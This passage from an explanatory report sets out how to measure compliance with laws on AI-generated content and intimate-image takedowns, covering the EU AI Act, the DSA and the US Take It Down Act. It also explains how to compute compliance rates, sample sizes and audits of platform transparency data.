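# How to measure whether rules on AI-generated content are followed

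## The rules on AI content and what complying with them means

Rules on AI-generated content are laws about the text, images, audio and video that AI systems produce. Most of them require companies that offer AI systems to mark the output so that software can recognise it, people who publish realistic fakes to disclose that they are fake, or online platforms to take down certain material within a fixed time. The takedown rules mainly cover sexual images shared without the consent of the person shown, whether a camera or an AI system made them. Lawyers and campaigners call sharing such images intimate image abuse. The main laws took effect in 2025 and 2026, so there is still little evidence on whether companies follow them.

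The basic measure is the compliance rate, the share of cases covered by a legal duty in which the company met that duty. Calculating it requires a close reading of the law, because the wording determines which cases the duty covers and what a company must do to meet it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its Article 50 contains the transparency duties. Under Article 50(2), providers (companies that make or offer AI systems) must ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text carry a machine-readable mark and that software can detect them as artificial. Under Article 50(4), deployers (people or organisations that use AI systems professionally) must disclose deepfakes, which are roughly AI-made pictures, recordings or videos that a viewer would wrongly take for genuine. They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters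 of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. A lighter form of disclosure is enough for plainly artistic or satirical work.

The AI Act counts people as deployers only if they use an AI system professionally, which excludes many cases. Someone who makes a fake video of a neighbour for fun and posts it is not a deployer and doesn't have to disclose anything under Article 50. The platform that hosts the video doesn't have to either, unless it made or used the AI system itself. An audit that counts every unlabelled deepfake on a social network as a breach of the Act will therefore greatly overcount breaches.

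Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement. Systems launched from 2 August onward had to mark their output from the first day. Researchers therefore need to know each system's launch date before they count unmarked output from those months as a failure.

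Two further documents add detail but are not law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how the EU's executive interprets Article 50. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the disclosure must reach people at their first interaction or exposure at the latest, so a label that appears a day after posting is late. Another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, calls the Commission's view of what counts as a deepfake strict.

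The other document is the Code of Practice, which has been final since 10 June 2026 and which companies can choose to sign. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) describes what signatories commit to. They mark most content with both digitally signed metadata (information stored in the file) and an imperceptible watermark (a pattern in the content itself). Free-form text cannot reliably hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (the word fragments in which language models write). Signatories also test their marks against paraphrase, translation and deliberate attack, and must make watermark detection work across companies by 2 February 2027.

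Signing the Code gives a company no legal presumption that it complies with Article 50. Signing is still easier, because a company that doesn't sign has to document for itself how its measures satisfy Article 50 and may face more requests for information. For an auditor, a broken Code commitment and a breach of Article 50 are therefore separate findings. For example, a signatory might not watermark a 300-token text and still argue that the law did not require it.

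That argument is possible because providers' marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only "as far as" technically feasible, given cost and the state of the art. In *Transparency as Architecture*, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) point out that none of the four adjectives has an operational definition, and that it is unclear who judges feasibility, by what standard and when. The paper dates from March 2026, before the Code and the guidelines, and the Code's testing commitments have since answered part of the complaint for signatories. But according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, 2026), the common technical standards were still unfinished when marking became due for older systems. For now, auditors have to choose their own test conditions and publish them.

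Researchers also disagree about what kind of mark Article 50(2) requires. Schmitt and colleagues read it as requiring both a label that people can understand and one that machines can read. Delbianco and colleagues read it as requiring only machine-readable marks, separate from the disclosures that deployers must make. The second reading fits the wording better. An auditor who adopts the first would fail every generator whose images carry a reliable watermark but no visible notice, which could lower the measured compliance rate from near 100% to near zero.

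A breach of Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The limit is the higher of the two figures, or the lower for small and mid-sized firms. National authorities enforce most of these rules. The AI Office, a Commission body, oversees most systems that a company builds on its own group's general-purpose model, and systems embedded in the largest platforms. 凤凰网 reports that Poland's authority, which opened on 28 October 2026, was the first national authority in the EU to begin operating.

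The Omnibus also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system built for this purpose, or one that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards when such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Deployers break it only by using a system in order to make such material. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. One forbidden image from a general-purpose generator therefore doesn't prove a breach. An investigator has to show that the result recurs and then examine what the provider had done to prevent it. Under the recitals, the explanatory part of the regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or "sufficiently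 reduce" its likelihood, but the recitals give no numerical threshold for "sufficiently".

An older law, the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, covers platforms. Very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess the systemic risks that their services create and take reasonable measures against them. Article 35 lists measures that this "may include", such as prominent marking of deepfakes. The DSA therefore does not strictly require labelling, and a platform that labels nothing could in principle comply by other means. A low labelling rate is evidence about how well a platform manages risk, but it does not by itself prove a violation.

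### The United States

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Section 3, which binds platforms, has applied since 19 May 2026. It covers websites, apps and online services that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for user-generated content, as well as any that publish non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of business. It excludes broadband providers, email providers, and sites that mostly carry material selected by their operators, where comments or chat are secondary.

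Covered platforms must give people a way to request removal. A valid request is in writing and has four parts:

- the signature, physical or electronic, of the person shown or of someone authorised to act for them
- an identification of the image, with information reasonably sufficient for the platform to find it
- a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information
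- contact details

The platform must remove the image "as soon as possible, but not later than 48 hours" after receiving such a request. Within the same period, it must also "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies".

The deadline for removal therefore starts when the platform receives a complete request. If the link is missing and the platform cannot reasonably find the image, the deadline does not start, and Section 3 does not require the platform to tell the sender this. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces Section 3, recommends in its guide for businesses that platforms give each request an identifying number and tell people whether they removed the content and, if they did not, why. A platform that ignores this advice does not break the law by doing so, but it will be much harder to audit.

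The duty to remove copies is the least settled part. It covers only known, identical copies and requires only reasonable efforts. The FTC guide more bluntly tells platforms that they "must find and remove these copies" within the 48 hours. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, gives "reasonable efforts" as its example of what remains uncertain. A cropped or recompressed version is probably not an identical copy, and a fresh upload a month later is an even harder case. For later uploads, the FTC only suggests hash matching, which compares a compact fingerprint of each upload with fingerprints of images the platform has already removed.

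The penalty is up to $53,088 per violation. Section 3 does not define what counts as one violation when a request lists twenty images, or when an image stays up for a month. Under the older FTC Act, each day of a continuing failure to comply with a rule counts as a separate violation, so the sums could grow quickly. On the day enforcement began, the FTC (2026) told platforms to be ready to demonstrate compliance. The week before, its chairman had written to fifteen large companies, including Meta, TikTok, X and Reddit. The agency also opened a website for complaints about ignored requests and missing request forms (FTC, 2026). In September, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026) urged people to use the site if a platform had not acted after 48 hours.

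### China, India, the United Kingdom and California

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for these labels. India's amended rules for online intermediaries, in force since 20 February 2026, require platforms to label synthetic media, remove unlawful content within three hours of a court or government order, and act on complaints about intimate images within two hours.

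The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act has required platforms to act against illegal content, including intimate image abuse, since 17 March 2025, but it set no removal deadline in hours. The government announced in February 2026 that it would legislate for a 48-hour deadline. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to embed hidden disclosures in AI-made images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. The legislature postponed the start of the Act to 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, large platforms in the state must show users the provenance data that files carry.

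### Duties to have a process and duties to reach a result

Some of these are process duties, which require a platform to have something in place, such as a request form that people can find. An investigator can check these by looking at each platform, and the answer is yes or no. Others are result duties, which require an outcome, such as an image being gone by a certain hour. An investigator has to check these case by case, and a compliance rate makes sense only for them.

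The FTC sent warning letters to twelve companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. It wrote that the companies appeared to have no way for victims to request removal. A process check like this doesn't require staff to send a removal request or time a takedown.

Neither kind of check can replace the other. A platform may have a clear form on every page but leave the requests unread. Another may remove everything within an hour through its ordinary "report" button and still be in breach because it has no process that meets the Act.

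Several duties fall in between because the law requires effort, and the result is only evidence of that effort. The table sorts the EU and US duties this way.

| Duty | Who bears it | What triggers it | Deadline | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mark AI output (AI Act, Art. 50(2)) | Provider | The system generates synthetic content | When the system produces it | Result, as far as technically feasible |
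| Disclose deepfakes (AI Act, Art. 50(4)) | Deployer | Professional use of AI to make one | First exposure at the latest | Result |
| Keep safeguards against intimate and child abuse images (AI Act, Art. 5) | Provider | Marketing a system that could foreseeably and repeatedly make them | From 2 December 2026 | Effort |
| Reduce systemic risks (DSA, Art. 35) | Very large platform | Risks the platform identifies | None in hours | Effort |
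| Offer a removal process (Take It Down Act) | Covered platform | Being a covered platform | From 19 May 2026 | Process |
| Remove the reported image (Take It Down Act) | Covered platform | Valid request | 48 hours | Result |
| Remove known identical copies (Take It Down Act) | Covered platform | The same request | 48 hours | Effort |

For the effort duties, a measured rate can show that something is wrong, and the legal question is then what the company did about it. This is also true, to a small extent, of the 48-hour rule. The FTC can punish only a failure to "reasonably comply", so a platform that misses two requests in a thousand during an outage has a much stronger defence than one that misses two hundred.

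### Turning the 48-hour rule into a rate

To calculate a compliance rate for a duty, an investigator has to decide what triggers the duty, who must comply, when the time limit starts, which cases to include in the total and what is exempt. The statute answers most of these questions for the 48-hour rule.

A valid request triggers the duty, which falls on the covered platform that receives it. The clock starts when the platform receives the request, not when someone posted the image, which may have been months earlier, or when a moderator first opened the request. Nights and weekends count, since the Act has no exception for them. Takedown latency, the time from a stated starting point to removal, can be measured from any of these moments, but only latency from receipt of a valid request shows whether the platform complied with the Act.

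The denominator is every valid request whose 48 hours have run out. Requests from the last two days of a study are excluded unless the platform has already dealt with them, because it still has time to act. One request may list many images, so the investigator must also choose whether to count images or requests. Counting images is closer to the statute, which requires removal of each depiction, while counting requests is closer to what a victim experiences. Either works if the report states which one it uses, but one request with forty links can greatly change the result in a small sample.

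The U.S. Congress made exceptions to the crime of publishing such images for police work, medical purposes, legal proceedings and some other uses. The crime also doesn't cover images of adults that are of public concern. Section 3 has neither limit, so a complete request about a newsworthy image still belongs in the denominator.

A case is harder to classify when a platform keeps an image up because it believes that the person consented. Under the Act's text alone, this looks like a failure to comply, because a request needs only a good-faith statement and the Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. But the platform could argue that it reasonably complied. It makes sense to report these refusals separately. Images that the uploader deleted before the platform acted also belong in their own category, because their removal is not evidence of whether the platform complies.

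An invented example shows how much the denominator matters. A platform receives 1,000 reports of intimate images in a month, each about one image. Of these, 200 lack a signature or a usable link and 60 concern images that are not on the platform, which leaves 740 valid requests. The platform removes 629 of those images within 48 hours and 60 later, and never removes the other 51.

| Calculation | Result |
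| --- | --- |
| Removed in time ÷ all reports (629 / 1,000) | 63% |
| Removed in time ÷ valid requests (629 / 740) | 85% |
| Removed in time ÷ all valid requests that ended in removal (629 / 689) | 91% |

Only the 85% is the compliance rate. The 63% counts requests that never started the 48-hour clock as failures by the platform. The 91% leaves out the worst cases, the 51 people whose images never came down. A firm that publishes "the share of removals we made within 48 hours" is using this last measure.

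The compliance rate also depends heavily on who decides whether a request is valid. If the platform had rejected as incomplete another 100 of the 111 requests it failed to meet in time, its rate would have been 98% (629 of 640), but no victim would have been better off. An outside check on validity would improve the measure more than any refinement of the timing.

The same steps work for marking under Article 50(2), where the trigger is an output and the denominator is a set of outputs, but exemptions matter more there. Systems that only assist with standard editing, or that do not substantially alter the user's input, do not have to mark their outputs, and neither do some systems authorised by law for fighting crime. The numerator is also less clear-cut. Whether an image has been taken down is a yes-or-no question, but a watermark detector can return an uncertain score, and Delbianco and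 colleagues propose that detectors report "inconclusive" as a separate result. In their simulation, texts near the Code's 200-token threshold could be too short for a firm conclusion after ordinary editing. Counting inconclusive results as failures gives a lower rate than setting them aside, so the auditor has to choose how to treat them before testing.

### How sure a sample can make us

A regulator with access to a platform's records can count every request. Everyone else has to estimate the compliance rate from a sample, usually with a 95% confidence interval, which is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated studies. If an investigator sends 100 requests and the platform meets 85, the interval runs from about 77% to 91%. With 1,000 requests and 850 met, it narrows to roughly 83% to 87%. Halving the width takes about four times as many tests.

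Suppose now that every test succeeds. Ten successes out of ten sounds like full compliance, but a platform that meets only 80% of its requests would manage it about one time in nine. To work out how many clean tests are enough, take the lowest rate the investigator wants to rule out, say 95%. If the true rate were exactly 95%, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. We want that chance to be below 5%:

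0.95ⁿ < 0.05

If the true compliance rate were 95%, the chance of every test passing would be 5.1% with 58 tests and 4.8% with 59. At lower compliance rates, it would be smaller. So concluding at 95% confidence that compliance is at least 95% takes 59 tests without a failure. At the same confidence, showing at least 90% compliance takes 29 tests without a failure, and showing at least 99% takes 299.

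This is a one-sided statement that gives only a lower bound. An investigator who wants a two-sided interval with a lower end of 95% needs 72 clean tests.

One failure in the 59 tests lowers the floor to about 92%. To establish a 95% floor despite failures, the investigator would have needed to plan for 93 tests with at most one failure, or 124 with at most two. The investigator has to set this plan before testing starts, because adding tests until the result looks right breaks the guarantee.

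The 59-test rule is also hard to pass. A platform that meets 99% of requests has only a 55% chance of completing the tests without a failure. A failure means that the investigator could not show 95% compliance, but it does not show that compliance is below 95%.

This assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the cases we care about. Fifty-nine reports of the same picture from the same account on the same afternoon are closer to one test than to 59, because one moderator's decision might settle them all. We also learn little from 59 well-written English requests about how a platform treats a frightened teenager writing in another language.

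No law discussed here sets 95%, or any other rate, as the pass mark, and each missed deadline is a possible violation by itself. Investigators choose a threshold to compare platforms and decide where to look harder, and they should explain their choice.

This report starts with the measure that takes the least work, reading the reports that firms publish about themselves. It then covers timing removals from outside the firms, sending test reports about planted content, prompting AI generators to see what they produce and whether they mark it, and checking whether platforms label that output. The last measures cover whether removed content comes back, how much rule-breaking content nobody reports, and how much lawful content platforms take down by mistake.

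## What firms' transparency reports show

A transparency report is a firm's published account of its content moderation, with counts and times. Google published the first in 2010, and other large platforms followed, mostly without a legal requirement. Reading these reports takes an investigator little effort, so it makes sense to start there. But calculating a compliance rate requires the number of cases in which a duty arose, and firms mostly publish the number of times they acted.

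### What the EU makes firms publish

The EU has the most detailed reporting rules. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, every provider of intermediary services, from web hosts to social networks, has had to report on its moderation at least once a year since 17 February 2024. Very large platforms and search engines must do so every six months. The reports cover orders from courts and authorities, the number of items taken down, and the error rates of automated moderation. Hosting companies also report the notices they received from users and from trusted flaggers, bodies with expertise in illegal content whose notices get priority. Platforms also report how many users they suspended for misusing the service.

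At first each firm chose its own layout and categories. Standard templates have applied since 1 July 2025. The categories in the EU's database of moderation decisions changed on the same date to match them, according to the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning transparency reporting obligations*. The templates have separate machine-readable files for government orders, notices, and action a platform took on its own initiative. The very large platforms published their first reports using the templates in February 2026, covering the second half of 2025, and a second round in August.

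Anyone can use these files to compute how many actions followed each hundred notices, what share of decisions software made alone, and how often a platform reversed itself on appeal. The number of actions per hundred notices is not a compliance rate, because many notices are mistaken and a platform does nothing wrong by rejecting them. One notice can also cover many items. The reports give times from notice to action too, but only in aggregate. The DSA requires platforms to act "in a timely manner" but sets no deadline in hours to compare these times with.

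### Equal counts, unequal compliance

Two hypothetical platforms, A and B, are subject to the American 48-hour rule. Each reports removing 10,000 intimate images in six months. For simplicity, each valid request concerns one image.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid requests | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Removed within 48 hours | 7,600 | 8,000 |
| Removed later | 200 | 1,500 |
| Never removed | 200 | 6,500 |
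| Removed without any request | 2,200 | 500 |
| **Total removals published** | **10,000** | **10,000** |
| **Compliance rate** | **95%** | **50%** |

Platform A met its duty in 7,600 of 8,000 cases (95%) and Platform B in 8,000 of 16,000 (50%). B was ten times as likely to miss the deadline for a victim's request, but the two platforms' headline figures are identical. B could truthfully announce that it met more requests on time than A did.

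The total also doesn't show how many removals were mistakes. It would be the same if 3,000 of B's removals were lawful pictures that someone wanted taken down.

*The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, by Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute, separates operational metrics, which count what a system did, from evaluation metrics, which require a person to judge whether the system was right. Meta's figures illustrate the difference. In late 2024 Meta acted on 66.6 million items of adult nudity and sexual activity, roughly double the previous quarter's total. Users may have posted more such material, or Meta may have become better at finding it or begun to remove innocent posts. The number of appeals stayed level while successful appeals more than doubled, so at least some of the rise was probably due to mistakes by Meta. Nobody outside Meta could say how much, because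 many people whose posts are removed never appeal.

The harmonised reports partly fill this gap, since their templates include the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation. Precision is the share of flagged items that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system caught. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures for eight large social networks. Most were close to perfect, but Facebook reported a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%, and YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for users' posts and a recall of 0.15%.

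YouTube's two figures can both be correct, which is a good reason to ignore accuracy. If they describe the same set of posts, about 1.1% of posts broke the rules and the system missed nearly all of them. Software that flagged nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate. The same arithmetic on Facebook's figures, which include an accuracy that rounds to 100.00%, implies that fewer than about one item in 10,000 broke the rules. A hundredfold difference between two large platforms is hard to believe, so they more likely measured different things. YouTube's reported recall of 99.96% for advertisements also suggests this.

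### What a statement of reasons records

When a platform removes or restricts something in the EU, it has to tell the user why. Online platforms must also file that explanation, without personal data, in a public database that the Commission has run since 25 September 2023. Each record is a statement of reasons. The European Commission's *API and Schema* gives the format in which platforms submit them, and these are the fields that matter most for an audit:

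| Field | What the platform enters | What an auditor can compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restriction | Limits on visibility, payment, service or the account | Share of decisions that removed content |
| Ground | Illegal, or against the platform's terms | Share that rest on law |
| Category and keywords | A type of problem, such as cyber violence against women | Volume of each type |
| Content type | Text, image, video, synthetic media, other | Share tagged as AI-made |
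| Source | Own initiative, a user's notice, a trusted flagger | Share that began with a complaint |
| Automation | Whether software detected the item, and whether it decided | Share without human involvement |
| Dates | Posting, decision, filing | Time online before action, and filing delay |

The data are fairly easy to access. The European Commission's *Explore Data Overview* lists a public dashboard for people without technical skills, downloadable files, an interface for researchers and a software package. The research interface covers six months of data, and the others cover five years.

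The database cannot show what share of valid complaints a platform acted on, because it records only the restrictions the platform imposed, not the complaints it ignored or rejected. It also does not record when a complaint arrived, and outsiders cannot look up the post behind a record to check whether the decision was right. It can show how long removed content had been online, which the next section uses.

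### What audits of the database found

The first large audit was *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), by Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci of Italy's National Research Council. They examined all 353.12 million records that eight social networks filed in the database's first 100 days. They compared the platforms field by field, then checked the records against the platforms' own transparency reports.

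Seven of the eight platforms cited a breach of their terms as the ground in more than 99% of their records, and LinkedIn did so in every record. X instead marked every record as illegal content. This seems inconsistent with its own keywords, since 43% of its records carried the keyword "other", with the explanation that the content violated a policy.

The 99% figure is a poor measure of how much illegal material the platforms removed, because a platform may remove an intimate image under its own ban on nudity without deciding whether the image also broke a law. LinkedIn and Pinterest have since stated that they file content that breaks both under their terms. Platforms can tick an optional box in the database to mark this overlap, but in the first 100 days only Snapchat did so, for 12.2% of its records. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) needed only illegal content for *Audit of takedown delays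 across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*. Filtering for records that platforms had marked illegal left 8,613 from Facebook for the whole of 2024, whereas Facebook filed about 184 million records of all kinds in the second half of 2025 alone. Counting only records marked illegal will miss nearly all removals of intimate images, while counting everything in the category for sexual content will include a great deal of consensual pornography.

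The reports and the database contradicted each other most on automation. Meta's reports described software that removes posts by itself, yet Facebook and Instagram labelled none of the decisions they filed as fully automated. TikTok's report for September 2023 put automatic removals at 45% of removed content other than advertising, compared with 95% in the database for a partly overlapping period.

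X was the clearest outlier. It reported about 2.05 million actions over 54 days but filed 466,400 records in 100 days. Its report described automated systems at length, but X stated in every record that it had used no automation. X also dated every decision to the day the user created the content, which is not believable for human moderators working alone. Truong and colleagues left X out of their study because of such patterns.

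Some errors were clearly unintentional. Snapchat filed a few hundred records as coming from trusted flaggers when the EU had not appointed any, because it ran an older programme of its own under the same name. Placeholder values also cause errors. Truong and colleagues had to discard 2,949 TikTok records that gave the date of the post as 1 January 2000, more than a decade before the app existed.

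The 2026 study by Trujillo and colleagues tested whether these were early problems that would go away, using the first harmonised reports and the 630 million records that the same eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025. The table compares figures from the two sources, which should match, for decisions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms. These make up the great majority of decisions.

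| Platform | In the database (millions) | In its own report (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 183.9 | 171.8 |
| Instagram | 53.1 | 55.9 |
| Pinterest | 168.6 | 184.3 |
| TikTok | 169.2 | 258.7 |
| Snapchat | 0.7 | 19.8 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| YouTube (without ads) | 0.17 | 30.0 |
| X | none | 20.9 |

The numbers of decisions that Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest gave in their transparency reports were within 10% of the numbers they filed. YouTube reported about 176 times as many decisions as it filed. Snapchat filed 1,755,538 records of actions that followed users' notices but included only 2,961 in its report. X filed nothing on 52 days of the half-year, and its typical record arrived a month after the decision. Yet X's transparency report was detailed and largely consistent, which led the researchers to suspect that separate teams handle the report and the filings.

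These comparisons show that at least one of two figures is wrong or measures something else, but not which one. Trujillo and colleagues list reporting errors and differences in legal interpretation, counting methods and cut-off dates as possible causes. They add that no comparison of this kind can find a decision missing from both sources. A mismatch is a reason to ask the platform for an explanation, but the table does not rank how well platforms moderate.

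Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, put more of the blame on the database itself. They reviewed its schema, guidelines and access arrangements, and concluded that these defeat its purposes before any analysis begins. They also ran regressions on 3.52 billion records from 20 months, covering the severity of restrictions, the classification of content as illegal and the speed of moderation, to test whether the data could answer questions that regulators care about. They concluded that the data fall short, partly because key information for tracking the spread of illegal content is missing and partly because the platforms' filing is unreliable.

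Stricter enforcement could make X file complete records, but it could not produce a figure that the schema doesn't ask for. The earlier audits also point to a problem between these two. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) reports that platforms formally meet the requirements but leave out many optional details that would make the records useful. Trujillo and colleagues have recommended since their first audit that the EU make more of these details mandatory.

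### AI labels in the database

The gaps are widest for rules on AI content. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) examined the database's coverage of labelling on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and found no option to filter for these platforms' labelling decisions. Labelling is among the types of visibility restriction in the 2023 audit, so part of the problem may be that platforms do not file labels in the database. They may also have no duty to, because a statement of reasons explains a restriction, and an "AI-generated" notice under a video that stays up and keeps its reach arguably restricts nothing.

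The database has a content type for synthetic media, which includes AI-generated content. Of the four platforms, only Instagram and X seem to use it. X's use is not informative because it gave that tag to nearly all of its roughly 218,000 records in the second half of 2025 and marked only a few dozen as text, which is odd for a site built on short written posts. TikTok never used the tag in that period, although it filled in the content type more fully than any other platform.

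Between January 2025 and September 2026, 9.31% of Instagram's statements of reasons concerned content tagged as synthetic media, and Instagram had removed or demoted 99.97% of that content. The second figure covers only posts that Instagram had already decided to act against, because only those enter the database. It leaves out AI images that Instagram labelled and left alone or never noticed, so it does not measure the share of AI-made posts that Instagram takes down. It shows only that when Instagram files a record about synthetic media, the record is almost always about enforcement against the post rather than a label.

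A regulator cannot use the database to calculate what share of deepfakes a platform labelled, or how many labels it applied. Companies that make AI generators are mostly absent too, because the DSA's reporting duties fall on intermediaries and Article 50 of the AI Act does not require providers to publish statistics on marking. Evidence on platforms' labelling and generators' marking therefore has to come from tests.

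### Figures on the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act does not require platforms to publish anything about the removal requests they receive. On the day the removal duty took effect, Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher who has studied AI-generated sexual abuse material for several years, argued in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that platforms should publish this information anyway.

Critics of the Act warned Congress that people would abuse the removal process. The Act sets no penalty for bad-faith requests and does not require platforms to offer an appeal, and its short deadline and protection for good-faith removals already encourage platforms to remove content without much thought. On the other hand, Pfefferkorn's research shows that victims live in fear that anyone who looks up their name will find the images, and a working removal process could relieve some of that fear. The Act may help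 victims, invite abuse, or both, and only the platforms have the data to show which.

Pfefferkorn asks for these figures, among others:

- the number of requests received, and the shares that the platform met and rejected as invalid
- the average time to removal
- the number of removals that the platform later reversed
- how many different people the requests concerned, and how many of the images showed adults, minors or people of unknown age
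- the names of companies that file requests as agents, and how many each filed

She also wants platforms to explain how they judge whether a request is valid and how they count one that falls under several laws. A request to remove a teenager's nude selfie could count as a Take It Down request, a report of child abuse material, a copyright claim or a report of a breach of the platform's terms, and a firm that counts it in only one category will report lower totals for the others.

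The list would cover most of the questions about abuse, but measuring compliance also requires the number of images removed within 48 hours of a valid request. The average removal time is not a substitute, because it can hide long delays. Suppose a platform removes 90 images after two hours each and another ten after 300 hours each. The average is just under 32 hours, well within the 48-hour limit, even though one image in ten took more than twelve days to remove. The share of requests that the platform rejected as invalid is almost as important, because rejected requests are left out of the total used to calculate compliance.

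Pfefferkorn thought reports on the first half of 2026 would come too soon and the end of 2026 was a fair target. As of early December, it is unclear whether any platform has published such figures. Firms usually report on the second half of a year early in the next one, so the first reports to cover a full six months of the duty should come out in early 2027. There is no central place for the figures, so an investigator will have to look through each company's report, starting with firms such as Google, TikTok and LinkedIn that already publish counts of copyright and child abuse removals.

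### What regulators can compel

A regulator can look beyond what a firm publishes. For the 48-hour rule, the useful record is the platform's log of requests, including when each one arrived, whether staff judged it valid and why, when the image came down, and what search for copies followed.

In the United States, the FTC can order a company to hand over documents, data and written answers through a civil investigative demand, and can ask a court to enforce the order. It has the same powers under the Take It Down Act as under its other consumer-protection rules. But Section 3 of the Act does not itself require platforms to keep a log, so a firm with poor records may have little to hand over. In the EU, the Commission can demand information from very large platforms and inspect their premises under the DSA. Article 40 also lets the Commission and the regulator in the platform's home country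 require data for checking compliance. Employees of these platforms can report harmful practices and send internal emails or data to the Commission through an anonymous channel.

Researchers have a narrower right of access. Those who meet conditions such as independence from commercial interests can obtain data that are already public on a very large platform. Internal data are open only to vetted researchers, who must belong to a research institution, obtain approval from a national regulator and publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, so a study of American removal requests would have trouble qualifying. The platforms' research interfaces for public data leave out the AI labels that a platform has added, so Rijsbosch and colleagues collected posts from the websites instead. Davy expects it will take some time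 to see how useful the newer vetted access is.

The DSA also requires very large platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. They must publish the auditor's report within three months of receiving it, together with their risk assessment and their response to the recommendations. Davy argues that the first audits hardly deal with how to measure whether moderation works, and that neither the audits nor the firms' risk reports usually contain the figures an outsider would need to judge this. Zornetta (2026) argues in the *Rutgers Law Record* that transparency reports can guide public policy only if there is a reliable way to verify what platforms claim in them. Zornetta also cites earlier work by Ben Wagner and colleagues on why the verifying body should be independent and sit outside the regulators.

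A simple audit could meet these objections. The auditor would draw perhaps 300 requests at random from the log, including ones the platform had rejected, and judge each afresh against the statute. If 85% were valid requests met on time, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The rejected requests matter most, because no other source shows whether the platform was right to reject them. Staff who misread the rule on signatures could reject many valid requests without meaning to hide anything.

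### Checks for errors and gaps

Most readers of these reports have no such access and must look for signs of trouble in the published numbers. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that many platforms do not explain clearly how they compile their statistics, so the checks have to start from the figures themselves. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) works through this kind of consistency testing for a single platform, Instagram. These six checks need only public data:

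1. **Compare totals across sources.** Match the report with the database for the same service, period and type of decision. Differences of a few percent are ordinary, but a ratio of 176 needs an explanation.
2. **Add up the parts.** X reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators overall.
3. **Plot the records by day.** Gaps suggest a broken pipeline. So do spikes: YouTube filed 732,400 decisions for 5 October 2023, against a daily median of 112,800, and marked almost all of them as made without automation.
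4. **Look for values that never vary.** A platform whose every record has the same delay or content type has probably filled in a default.
5. **Read the text beside the numbers.** A firm that describes automated removal in prose and files none in the database has contradicted itself.
6. **Check what the firm counted.** Advertisements, whole accounts and single posts often share a column, and a change in the mix can look like a change in performance.

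The Commission also runs consistency checks, and its *General FAQ* says that some of them may change the contents of the database. Anyone who downloads the data should therefore record the date of the download.

Analysts should decide how to treat missing data before they calculate a compliance rate. For example, a platform might report 10,000 valid requests, of which it met 8,800 on time and 400 late, and give no outcome for the other 800. Dropping those 800 gives a compliance rate of 96% (8,800 of 9,200), but this assumes that the platform handled them as well as the rest. It may have done worse, since requests that got lost inside the company are likely to have no recorded outcome. It is safer to publish both the lowest and highest possible rates, which are 88% if the platform met none of the 800 on time and 96% if it met them all. If that range is too wide to be useful, the regulator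 should ask for the missing records before it draws any conclusion about the platform.

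## Timing how long removals take

Anyone who can open a web page can measure its takedown latency, the time it takes to be removed, without seeing the platform's records. Published figures often don't state the starting point, and the choice of starting point can change the result from one day to more than two weeks.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Removal time can be measured from when someone posts the image, when the platform first receives a complaint about it, or when the platform receives a valid removal request. Time from posting measures how long the public could see the image, including the period before anyone told the platform. Time from the first complaint measures how fast the platform responds once told. The 48-hour limit in the US Take It Down Act starts when the platform receives a valid request, so a platform that spends a day checking who sent one has used a day of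 its 48 hours. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that the Act does not require platforms to verify a claim or the claimant's identity.

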